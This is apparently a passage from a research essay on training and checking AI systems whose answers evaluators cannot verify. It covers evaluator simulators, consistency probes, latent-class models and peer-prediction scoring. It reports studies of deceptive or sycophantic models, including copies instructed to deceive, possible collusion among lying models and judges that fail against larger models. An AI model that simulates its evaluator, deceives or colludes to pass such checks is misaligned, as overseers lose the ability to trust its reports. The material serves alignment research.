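Friedl and colleagues prove that training may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. They compare the goal of giving the most probable true answer with the goal of matching the evaluator. The same policies are best for both goals in training, but the goals call for different answers when the evaluator errs. An agent that tries to match the evaluator everywhere is robustly capable in training, so an indifferent method may produce it.

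Indifference, the assumption that training may produce any capable agent, is a strong one. Given this assumption, proving the theorem only requires showing that the evaluation simulator is one of those agents, not that training is likely to produce it. In their abstract, Friedl and colleagues state the result for every strategy that uses feedback and depends only on behaviour, without mentioning this condition. But a method that depends only on behaviour can still favour one kind of agent, for example because its algorithm finds simple solutions first. If honest agents were simpler, the theorem wouldn't apply to such a method, but the Game of Life example shows that we can't assume they are.

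### Judges who see only the text

A related argument concerns supervisors who see only a model's written answer. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) give the example of asking a model what Dr Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. An honest model reports the conclusion if the study exists and declines to answer if Yamamoto is invented. Suppose honesty means doing this at least 90% of the time in each case. A model whose behaviour depends only on the wording of the question would have to answer it at least 90% of the time and also decline it at least 90% of the time, which is impossible.

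That proof assumes the model behaves the same way in both worlds. But in a world where the study exists, the model may have been trained on it, and would then have different weights and might answer differently.

Mason and Anand's second theorem allows for this kind of difference by letting the model consult documents, and it gives the supervisor a limited budget for checking. If checking a plausible answer would exceed that budget whether or not the study exists, the supervisor sees the same thing in both cases and has to give the same reward. The reward therefore can't teach the model to answer when the study exists and decline when it doesn't. They conclude that no training method can produce the honest behaviour. That conclusion is too strong, because the model might still learn to decline from other questions that the supervisor can check within the budget, and then do the same here.

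The paper's abstract extends the result to training on human feedback. The paper later restricts it to checks on models already in use, because people who label training data can spend much longer on each example. But labellers can't check an inaccessible answer however long they spend on it, so the argument about identical rewards applies to training as well.

Mason and Anand also tested what judges can learn from text alone. Invented answers tended to be longer, and judging by length alone gave an AUROC of 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. Combining several features of the text never raised the overall AUROC above 0.70. Adding judges who read the same text provides no new evidence, just as adding labellers who watch the same footage provides none.

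### Telling the model who is judging

Real training may be less indifferent than Theorem 5.2 assumes. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) cite 2023 experiments in which Collin Burns and colleagues trained strong models on weaker models' labels. The strong models avoided some of the errors in those labels, but not all. Harris and colleagues think the remaining errors are often systematic ones, such as rewarding agreement with the user, which give a model a simple way to earn reward.

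One proposal is to attach a description of the evaluator to every training example. The model sees feedback from evaluators of varying quality and learns how the rewarded answer changes with the description. When the model is used, the developers give it a description of an ideal evaluator who never appeared in training. A model that simulates this evaluator would give correct answers. The developers thus accept that the model may simulate its evaluator, and try to choose which evaluator it simulates.

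Harris and colleagues tested this on a language model with about 7 billion weights. Each prompt contained a one-digit addition and a user's answer, and the model had to reply that the answer was correct or incorrect. When the answer was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for replying "incorrect" and *s* for replying "correct", where *s* varied between 0.5 and 1.5. A label in the prompt gave the evaluator's "suggestibility", which was *s* as a percentage of its maximum. After training, the researchers set the label to 0%, well below the lowest value used in training.

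Across nine runs of each version, the model accepted an average of 21.6% of wrong answers with accurate labels, 47.9% without labels, and 47.6% with randomly shuffled labels. Its overall accuracy was 73.8% with accurate labels and 51.5% without labels. But the results varied widely, because three of the nine runs with accurate labels failed to overcome the original model's tendency to agree.

The reward formula makes this a weaker test than it appears. Because *s* averaged 1, a model without labels received the same average reward for accepting a wrong answer as for correcting it. Accurate labels showed the model when correcting the user would bring more reward, which was when *s* was below 1, in about half of the training examples. The 0% label therefore extended a pattern that training had already rewarded. For a question that no evaluator can answer, developers would have no examples of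 rewarded corrections, because none of their evaluators could recognise the correct answer to reward it.

Their other experiment had no unbiased examples. They trained a model with 8 billion weights on political texts labelled with one of four progressive or conservative points of view, then asked it for an unbiased one. An automated grader judged 64.8% of pairs of answers on opposing positions to be even-handed, compared with 49.8% when the training texts had no labels. The original model scored 82.0%, although it also refused more requests. The model could therefore already give even-handed answers before the experiment, and the labels may mainly have limited how much the biased training reduced that ability. The grader came from the same family of models as the one that wrote the training texts, which Harris and colleagues acknowledge may have affected the scores.

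One of two objections that Harris and colleagues discuss is that developers may describe their evaluators wrongly, in which case the model learns from the wrong description. They reply that it is easier to describe how feedback goes wrong than to give correct feedback. That is plausible for a known fault such as suggestibility, but in the vault case the developers would have to describe errors they don't know they are making.

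The other objection is that a model might treat the description of an ideal evaluator as a clue to which real evaluators are likely to grade it. It would then answer as the best of those evaluators would. Harris and colleagues expect the model to take the description seriously to some extent, but say they are uncertain.

### Which premise each alternative drops

The case against relying on labels assumes that only the labels separate one capable model from another, that the evaluator judges from fixed evidence, that the reward depends only on behaviour, and that the correct answers are never revealed. Each of the main alternatives drops one of these assumptions.

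| Alternative | Premise it drops | What it does instead |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency checks | Only labels separate one capable model from another | Adds constraints between answers that need no labels, so two models that match every label can still score differently |
| Debate | The evaluator judges from fixed evidence | Changes what the evaluator sees, by having opponents point out flaws in each other's claims |
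| Interpretability | The reward depends on behaviour alone | Looks at the model's internal computation, as Mallen and colleagues did with their probes |
| Audits | The correct answers never come to light | Reveals some answers later, so that developers can base rewards on the facts in those cases |

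## Checking answers for consistency with one another

If the AI that guards the diamond answers that the diamond is in the vault and also that a thief has driven away with it, at least one of those answers is false, and nobody has to open the vault to discover this. Developers can therefore find some of a model's errors without knowing any of the correct answers.

Suppose an evaluator asks ten yes-or-no questions and then the opposite of each, such as "Is the diamond missing?" after "Is the diamond in the vault?" There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways to answer all twenty. Only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them never give the same answer to a question and its opposite. The check eliminates 99.9% of the possibilities, but 1,023 of the remaining 1,024 contain errors. Logical connections among the ten questions might eliminate more.

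### Betting against an inconsistent forecaster

Probabilities can contradict each other too. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.6 both to an event happening and to it not happening. One ticket pays £1 if the event happens, and another pays £1 if it doesn't. By her own forecasts each ticket is worth £0.60, so she should be willing to buy both at that price. If a bettor sells her both, she pays £1.20 and gets back £1, so she loses £0.20 whether or not the event happens.

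| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| She pays for both tickets | −£1.20 | −£1.20 |
| Ticket A pays her | £1.00 | £0 |
| Ticket B pays her | £0 | £1.00 |
| Her total | −£0.20 | −£0.20 |

The bettor makes £0.20 without knowing anything about the event. If the forecaster had given 0.4 both times, the bettor would instead buy both tickets from her for £0.80 and collect £1.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use this kind of guaranteed profit, known as arbitrage, to measure inconsistency. In their version the prices shift as the bettor trades, and the score is the largest profit the bettor can guarantee. If the forecaster gives *a* to an event and *b* to its opposite, the score is

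−2 ln(√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*)).

Two forecasts of 0.6 score 0.04. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 score 0.01, the level at which Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 would cost the forecaster the same £0.10 at fixed prices, but they score 0.057 because the formula gives a gap more weight when a probability is close to 0 or 1.

### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

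Consistency checks can find errors even in systems that outperform every human. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that rates positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Rotating or mirroring a board with no pawns and no castling doesn't change who should win, so the rating should stay the same. Across 200,000 such positions, the rating changed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. A search designed to find failures found up to nine times more large failures than random sampling. Whenever the two ratings differed, at least one was wrong, but the test couldn't show which.

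The language models that Fluri and colleagues tested were much less consistent. GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite should add up to 1, but in 10.9% of pairs the total was off by more than 0.2. This fell to 2.9% when they told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question first and answer both. But the failure rate on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. That is only about five more failures in 104 questions, which is weak evidence of a trade-off. Still, there is no sign here that fixing one kind of inconsistency fixes others.

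Paleka and colleagues used a withheld-answer test to find out whether consistency predicts accuracy. The questions came from forecasting websites and news articles and had resolved in mid-2024, after the models' training data ended. The researchers compared each forecaster's inconsistency with its Brier score. Their combined arbitrage measure correlated with the Brier score at 0.62 on the website questions and 0.49 on the news questions, so less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate. The single check with the strongest correlations, 0.92 and 0.71, was whether the probability of *P*, multiplied by the probability of *Q* given *P*, equalled the probability of both.

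The simplest check, on a question and its opposite, did much worse. Its correlation was 0.60 on the website questions and −0.36 on the news questions, where the more consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate. Some of the overall relationship exists because more capable models do better at most things. The models' error rates on a general-knowledge exam predicted their Brier scores nearly as well as the combined measure did, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.38.

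Forecasts can also be consistent without being informative. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten types of check perfectly. Paleka and colleagues tried to improve a small model, GPT-4o-mini, by replacing its forecasts with consistent ones. If the model gives a 60% chance both to an event happening and to it not happening, their formula changes both forecasts to 50%, even if the event is nearly certain or nearly impossible. The adjusted forecasts did better on the checks used to adjust them, but not reliably better on other checks or in accuracy. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on such checks could learn to pass them without forecasting any better.

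### Searching for truth inside a model

Consistency can also serve as a training signal. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used it to train a probe with no labels, a method they called Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", they write one version that ends in "Yes", *x*⁺, and one that ends in "No", *x*⁻. They run the model on both and record its activations. From each they subtract the average for all versions with the same ending, so that the probe doesn't merely detect the word "Yes". The probe then converts the activations into probabilities that each version is true, *p*(*x*⁺) and *p*(*x*⁻). Training minimises the average of this loss over all the questions:

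[*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]² + min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}².

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. A probe could satisfy that term by giving 0.5 to everything, so the second term adds 0.25 when both probabilities are 0.5. The second term alone would allow the probe to give 0 to both versions, but the first term then adds 1. The loss is zero only when one version gets 1 and the other gets 0.

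The loss is the same whichever version the probe assigns a 1, so a probe that swaps true and false does equally well. Burns and colleagues reported the more accurate of the two readings, which they could identify only because they had the answers, though they also outline a way to choose without labels.

Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own outputs and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct answers. Burns and colleagues then put a series of wrongly answered questions before each prompt. One model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy on that model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model seems to have still represented the right answers internally while its outputs got worse, though the unfamiliar prompt may have caused the drop, since correctly answered questions had much the same effect.

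### Other features that pass the same test

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy these consistency conditions, although Burns and colleagues had argued that few features of a model other than truth would. For example, a probe could give 1 to the "Yes" version and 0 to the "No" version of every question with an even number of letters, and do the reverse for all other questions. The two probabilities would always add up to 1 and the smaller would always be 0, so the loss would be zero.

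The theorem shows that such solutions exist, but not that training finds them. To test whether it does, Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments with film reviews, where the probe should detect whether the review is positive. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the CCS probes identified the added word perfectly. When they instead added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random, the probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that these probes may only have detected whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt.

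They also compared CCS with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the activations vary most and ignores consistency. The two methods agreed more often than their accuracies alone would predict. This suggests that CCS worked because truth was often the most prominent remaining difference between the paired statements, and that the consistency loss contributed little.

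Laurito, Maiya and colleagues proposed a fix in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024). They group similar pairs of activations and subtract the averages within each group, which should largely cancel out a distraction such as "Banana". This works only if the grouping captures the distraction and truth is the most prominent feature left.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, add a second requirement. A set of labels should be free of contradictions, and the model should also be able to predict each label from the others. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), gives a set of labels the score

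α × (sum of the log probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions),

where α sets the balance between the two parts. A contradiction might be labelling two different answers to the same sum "true". The search for a high-scoring set works like this:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight, and resolve any contradictions.
2. Pick another example, or return to an earlier one, and give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the rest.
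3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent ways of relabelling the pair and keep the one with the best score.
4. Keep the change if the total score rises. If it falls, keep the change only with some probability, which shrinks as the search goes on.
5. Repeat, then train the model on the finished labels.

Wen and colleagues compared the results with those from training on other labels and from CCS. They used models that had only been pretrained on text.

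| Task | ICM's labels | Other labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school maths problems | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) | 67.0% |
| Judging answers about common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's labels) | 53.0% |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) | not reported |

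The blog task is the most relevant to inaccessible answers, because people scored only 60% on it. A coherent set of labels brought out something in this task that the model could detect and the human labellers mostly could not. The result for helpful replies is weaker evidence, because the "correct" answer was the majority verdict of four people. The method may just have been good at predicting what people approve of.

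Wen and colleagues designed a task to make ICM fail. They decided that the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, but did not tell the model. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model connected a poem's quality with the sun. The method can bring out a concept only if that concept is already prominent in the model.

In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) try to explain where the accuracy comes from. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the log of the probability that the model gives to the whole set, computed by conditioning each answer on those before it. ICM's score is similar but conditions each answer on all the others. The most coherent set is also the one with the shortest description in a code built from the model's probabilities. Qiu and colleagues prove that, among methods that fit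 some correct labels while penalising long descriptions, the best guarantee of accuracy comes from using the probabilities closest to the process that generates the correct answers. They argue that a model trained on a vast amount of text offers the best available approximation.

On this account, the text the model learned from provides the supervision. For methods that use no labels, such as ICM, the link to the theorem is still a conjecture. The account also gives a reason to worry about inaccessible answers, because if most writing about a question repeats the same mistake, the most coherent set of answers may repeat it too.

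### Three harder tests

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that earlier experiments were too easy because truth was usually the most prominent feature of the data, true and false examples were equally common, and every question had an answer the model could give. They removed these advantages one at a time.

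They tested CCS, PCA and a prompting method in which the model labels examples and then uses its own labels as a guide for the next round. They used the prompting method instead of ICM because it takes much less compute and had produced labels of similar accuracy in earlier work. They also trained an "easy-to-hard" probe on correct answers to an easy task (comparing the sizes of numbers) and applied it to a harder one. They also tested CCS combined with easy labels, and ensembles that pool the scores of 128 or 256 probes. Some ensembles weighted each probe by whether it agreed with the others, and some by how well it did on the easy task.

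**Features more prominent than truth.** In one experiment, the model had to choose which of two solutions to a maths problem was correct. When the prompt added that a professor favoured one of them, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Changing the punctuation of one solution moved most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense moved most by less than 2. In another experiment, the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct. Every method except the ensembles of PCA probes gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. When the prompt asked whether comments were sexually explicit, only the repeated prompting method clearly avoided labelling them by toxicity. The repair by Laurito and colleagues made no appreciable difference when Canavan and colleagues tried it on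 the maths problems with the professor's opinion.

In the test of unbalanced examples, the methods had to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones after training on sets in which 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe. Only the easy-to-hard probe achieved an AUROC above 0.75. It reached 0.87 with a model of 70 billion weights but only 0.67 with one of 8 billion, and the imbalance didn't affect it because it never used those examples. On the maths problems, CCS and PCA got significantly worse when every training example was correct, but did as well as usual or better when every example was wrong. The latter result surprised Canavan and colleagues, who had expected subtracting the averages to remove the information about truth in that case.

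**Questions the model can't answer.** Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political opinions, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give confident scores to the maths and middling scores to the opinions. They measured what share of the variation in scores came from the maths. This share is 50% if both kinds of statement receive the same spread of scores, and close to 100% if the opinions all receive similar middling scores. Some methods ranked the maths solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8, but none reached 60% on this measure. The test may be less informative about determinate questions, because a political opinion of this kind has no correct answer for a model to be ignorant of.

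The ensembles helped with some distracting features, as in the test on political statements, but no method did well throughout. The unsupervised probes also had an advantage because Canavan and colleagues used the correct answers to decide which end of each probe's scale meant "true". In practice, no correct answers would be available to show that a probe was tracking a professor's opinion rather than the truth.

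### Coherent answers that are false

An evaluation simulator can pass these checks too. If a thief has tampered with the camera, a simulator of the person watching might answer that the diamond is in the vault, that nobody has entered and that the camera is working. Those answers are false, but they don't contradict one another. Farquhar and colleagues expect that more consistency conditions wouldn't remove the problem. Powerful models will probably represent what various people believe, because this helps predict what those people write, and those beliefs will also tend to satisfy the conditions.

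Real people contradict themselves, so a model that imitated them exactly would fail some of the checks. But training the model to be consistent could just as well teach it to simulate a more careful person, who reasons without error from the same footage. The model would then still answer that the diamond is safe.

Consistency checks are more useful when they connect an inaccessible answer to something people can observe. If the pedestal has a scale that reads zero, a model can't consistently answer both that the diamond is on the pedestal and that the scale works. But a simulator takes into account everything the evaluator can see, including the scale. If a thief has left a weight in the diamond's place, "the diamond is there" and "a thief has swapped it for a weight" each belong to a consistent set of answers, and checking for contradictions can't show which set is true.

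## Scoring answers by agreement between independent sources

Consistency checks compare a model's answers with one another. Developers can also compare answers from separate sources, such as several people or several models. If the sources make mistakes independently, developers can work out how often they are right from how often they agree, even though nobody has any of the correct answers.

### Inferring accuracy from agreement

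Suppose two judges answer a long list of yes-or-no questions and agree on 82% of them. Assume that they are equally accurate, that each errs as often when the answer is yes as when it is no, and that a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other any more or less likely. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if each is right with probability *a*,

*a*² + (1 − *a*)² = 0.82.

This has two solutions, *a* = 0.9 and *a* = 0.1. Judges who are wrong 90% of the time would agree as often as judges who are right 90% of the time, so we have to assume our judges do better than guessing.

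With three judges, we no longer need to assume equal accuracy. Suppose A and B agree on 74% of the questions, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Under the other assumptions, each of these numbers equals (2*a* − 1) for one judge multiplied by (2*a* − 1) for the other. For judge A,

(2*a* − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64,

so A is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 70% for C.

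Now suppose the judges are perfect except on 10% of the questions, where the same misleading cue fools all of them. They always agree, so the calculation puts their accuracy at 100%, but it is really 90%.

Le Verrier and Adams made a mistake of this kind. Working separately, they calculated nearly the same position in the sky for Neptune, close to its real one. They also nearly agreed on its distance from the Sun, at about 36 and 37 times the Earth's, but the real figure is 30. Both had started from Bode's law, a numerical pattern in the spacing of the known planets that Neptune does not follow.

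### Diagnostic tests with no definitive answer

Doctors and vets face the same problem when no definitive test for a disease exists. They use latent-class models, which treat each patient's true condition as an unobserved variable and estimate it together with the tests' error rates. In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene applied such a model to anaesthetists' ratings of patients' fitness for a general anaesthetic. Their method takes the most common rating as each patient's provisional answer. It uses these answers to estimate each doctor's error rates, then revises the answers, giving more weight to the more accurate doctors. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stabilize.

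Hui and Walter worked out when such estimates are possible for diagnostic tests. A test's sensitivity (Se) is the probability that it is positive for someone who has the disease, and its specificity (Sp) is the probability that it is negative for someone who doesn't. If a proportion *p* of the population has the disease, then the probability that two tests are both positive is

Se₁Se₂*p* + (1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂)(1 − *p*),

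as *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* sets out. The first part covers sick animals that both tests detect, and the second covers healthy ones that both get wrong. There is a similar equation for every other pattern of results.

To solve the equations, researchers need at least as many independent counts as unknowns. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* does the counting for three tests in one population. There are eight possible patterns of results, but the total number of subjects is fixed, so only seven counts are independent. There are also seven unknowns, namely the prevalence and two error rates for each test. The same reasoning gives the other rows here:

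| Design | Unknowns | Independent counts |
|---|---|---|
| Two tests, one population | 5 | 3 |
| Two tests, two populations | 6 | 6 |
| Three tests, one population | 7 | 7 |
| Four tests, one population | 9 | 15 |

The two-population design also requires the disease to be more common in one population than in the other, and each test to be equally accurate in both.

All these results depend on conditional independence. *Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies* explains that once we know whether a subject has the disease, the result of one test should not change what we expect from another. Without that assumption, we can't just multiply Se₁ by Se₂ in the equation. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* warns that the assumption often fails, because different tests may measure the same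 substance or all work less well in mild cases. Ignoring the dependence can bias the estimates.

*Diagnostic accuracy of three tests for Salmonella Typhi infection in adult patients* applies the three-test design to typhoid in Nairobi and treats the tests as independent because they have different targets. But two of the three detect antibodies, so a patient who has not yet produced any could test negative on both. With seven counts and seven unknowns, no data are left over to check the independence assumption.

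A fourth test would leave six counts to spare, which could show that some tests depend on each other more than others do. It still wouldn't expose an error common to all four. If every test detected antibodies, the model would divide patients by whether they had antibodies, and the data would fit that division perfectly.

### Paying for surprisingly common answers

Latent-class models assume that respondents answer as they would if nobody were scoring them. If developers reward agreement, a respondent does best by giving the answer she expects most others to give, even if she thinks it is wrong.

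In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian Truth Serum, a payment that avoids this. Each respondent answers a question and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. Her payment has two parts. The information score is the logarithm of the ratio of the share of people who gave her answer to the geometric mean of the shares predicted for it, so it is positive if her answer is more common than people predicted. The prediction score is zero if her predictions match the actual shares, and negative otherwise.

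Suppose 100 people answer the question "Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?" The correct answer is no, because the capital is Harrisburg, but 65 people say yes. They predict that 80% of people will say yes. The 35 who say no realise that it is an easy mistake to make, and predict 65%. The average predictions come to 74.4% for "yes" and 24.3% for "no". With natural logarithms and equal weight on the two parts, the payments are:

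| | People who say yes | People who say no |
|---|---|---|
| Information score | ln(0.65 / 0.744) = −0.135 | ln(0.35 / 0.243) = 0.364 |
| Prediction score | −0.061 | 0 |
| Total | −0.196 | 0.364 |

"No" is the surprisingly popular answer because more people gave it than the group predicted. In 2017 Prelec and two colleagues proposed choosing the surprisingly popular answer instead of the majority's. Their method works here because the minority knows the truth and knows that most people don't.

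The scoring rewards honesty because respondents reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who believes the answer is no expects more people to say no than someone who believes it is yes does, so she expects the group to underestimate how common her answer is. People who believe the answer is yes expect the same about their answer, although in this example they are wrong. Prelec proved that in a large population whose members start from the same assumptions, honest answers form an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest.

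Prelec's payment gives developers a reason to expect honest answers, but not true ones. He designed it for subjective questions, where there is nothing to find out beyond what people think. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) make the same distinction in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, where they use the payment as the reward for training a language model. The model answers the same prompt several times, and each answer is treated as a respondent. On true-or-false questions, training reduced how often the model changed its answer under pressure from the user from 23% to 4%, and raised its accuracy under pressure from 80% to 93%. The model had evidently been abandoning correct answers. But if it had a false belief, all the answers in the group would tend to reflect it.

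Mytsyk and colleagues' comparison of four payments also suggests that the honest equilibrium may not have produced the improvement. The Robust BTS variant has an honest equilibrium too, but it did not reduce the model's tendency to give in. The payments that worked all gave a higher reward to rarer answers. Mytsyk and colleagues only conjecture that this explains the improvement, since they tested the payments on one set of questions.

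### Predicting one model's answer from another's

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a related form of peer prediction, which scores an answer by how much it helps to predict other respondents' answers. Their method can handle long written answers and involves three roles. The source is the model that receives the score, and the target is another model that has answered the same question. The expert is a third model, possibly much weaker, that estimates the probability of the target's answer with and without seeing the source's. The source's score is

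log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer).

If the source's answer raises the expert's probability from 0.02 to 0.08, the source scores ln 4 = 1.39. If it lowers the probability to 0.01, the source scores −0.69. The models take turns as source and target, and each model's final score is its average as a source. This method doesn't require the expert to decide whether an answer is correct.

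The expert's prompt describes two students, Alice and Bob, who answer questions separately. It includes both students' answers to three earlier questions, then a new question with Alice's answer. The researchers measure the probability the expert gives to the exact wording of Bob's answer, then repeat this with Alice left out of the prompt.

Knowing the true answer to a question can help someone predict a false one. In a talk about the method, Qiu and colleagues ask how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around a circle of radius 3, and then what a random person in the room would say. The answer is four, but three is a natural guess. The College Board's answer key listed three when a version of this puzzle appeared on the SAT in 1982. Someone who has worked out that the answer is four can often see why others would say three, but someone who says three has little reason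 to expect others to say four.

Qiu and colleagues prove that honest reporting by all the participants and experts is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher expected payment. When everyone is honest, a source's expected score is the mutual information between its answer and the target's, which measures how much knowing one helps predict the other. Altering an answer can't increase it. But another equilibrium can give the same expected payments, because if every model swapped "true" and "false" and the expert expected them to, each answer would be exactly as useful for predicting the others.

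The theorem assumes a common prior, meaning that all the models start with the same probabilities for how one another's answers are related. Qiu and colleagues call this unrealistic, and prove a second theorem for models whose priors differ but come from the same population. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium if there are enough participants and experts. If a question has four options and nobody ever gives an option a probability below 1%, their formula requires about 7,500 participants and as many experts to guarantee with 95% probability that lying gains a model no more than 0.1 on average. Fewer might be enough in practice, but the main experiments used four participants and one expert.

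Neither theorem mentions the correct answer, and the score rewards anything that the models' honest answers have in common.

### What the experiments found

Qiu and colleagues took 37,079 questions from existing tests in 85 domains and used the correct answers only to measure accuracy afterwards. Four copies of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters answered the questions, one of them instructed to deceive. The expert had 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many.

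To see whether the scores could repair a dishonest model, they trained one on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers, making the higher-scoring answer in each pair more probable relative to the other. This recovered most of the accuracy lost in the deceptive training. Training on pairs chosen by an ordinary AI judge, which rates each answer from 1 to 10, recovered less, even when the judge had 7 billion weights. However, the repaired model had been able to answer the questions before the deceptive training, and the same procedure made little difference to a Llama model that had never been trained to deceive.

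In another experiment, the researchers gave copies of one model honest or deceptive instructions and tested how well each method's scores identified the honest copies. AI judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction improved as the size gap widened, and still worked when the model was over 100 times as large as the expert. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert has to rely on the source's answer to predict the target's, while a capable expert can work it out by itself, so a misleading answer harms the weak expert's prediction more and lowers the source's score more.

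That advantage is less clear in their other results. When they compared honest and deceptive copies in pairs, the honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the models, and the highest figure came from using an expert larger than the participants. The correlation between an answer's score and whether it was correct was 0.19 with an expert of half a billion weights and −0.16 with one of 7 billion, so correct answers tended to receive lower scores with the larger expert. With an AI judge of 7 billion weights, the correlation was 0.24. Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations with a right-or-wrong outcome are usually low, but that doesn't explain why one was negative.

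The method also worked better in some subjects than in others. The correlation between a domain's average score and its accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. In mathematics and biology, capable models may reach similar answers through sound, structured reasoning. In general knowledge, where accurate answers tended to score worse, the models may have been predicting one another's misconceptions.

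### When most participants are deceptive

The theorems cover the case where one model departs from honesty and the rest remain honest. In their appendix, Qiu and colleagues also report tests with one, two or three deceptive participants out of four, but they don't claim to have solved collusion.

With an expert of 7 billion weights, honest participants scored higher than deceptive ones when only one participant was deceptive, but lower when two or three were. With an expert of 360 million weights, honest participants still scored higher when two were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were.

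For that smaller expert, they also calculated how one participant's score would change if it alone switched between honesty and deception. Honesty scored better overall, however many of the others were deceptive. This is encouraging because training rewards each model for improving its own score. But the deceptive copies shared only their instructions to mislead, with no plan for making their lies match and no experience of which lies scored well. Gao and colleagues have proved that agents can gain by coordinating on signals that take little effort to obtain and have nothing to do with the question, and the models had no chance to learn to do this in these tests.

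### Errors that models share

Sources can agree on a falsehood without any of them lying. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. The comparison is a little unfair to voting, because identifying the best model requires some correct answers. But voting couldn't identify which models were right on the questions that most models got wrong.

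The surprisingly popular answer should help in that situation. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested it and four other ways of combining answers, using 25 answers from each of five models. None of the methods consistently improved on a single answer, and all did no better than chance at forecasting events after the models' training. On yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, choosing the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time. The figure is that high partly because the exam's compilers rejected questions that leading models could already answer. Still, it shows that the models lacked a minority that knew the truth and anticipated the others' mistake. *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?* (Liu) had four models judge 871 items of code review, and found that every version of Prelec's method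 was about one percentage point less accurate than a majority vote but gave better-calibrated confidence levels.

Voting can work well when models make different mistakes. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), several models helped choose among 12 solutions written by one strong model. Their consensus beat the most common answer among the strong model's own solutions on all seven benchmarks, by 0.5 to 20 percentage points. Questions that the models get wrong together, which the paper calls the shared-error floor, limited the improvement.

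That floor may become more of a problem as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that when two models are both wrong, they are more likely to give the same wrong answer if they are individually accurate or come from the same developer. Some agreement may have nothing to do with knowledge. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed models strings of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. There was no right answer, but some pairs of models agreed well above chance, scoring up to 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

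Qiu and colleagues could measure accuracy because their questions came from exams with answer keys, and honesty because they had written the instructions to deceive. Honest models have a good chance of answering most such questions correctly because they have learned enough from people who knew the answers. The experiments therefore do not establish how the scores behave when every honest participant holds the same false belief.

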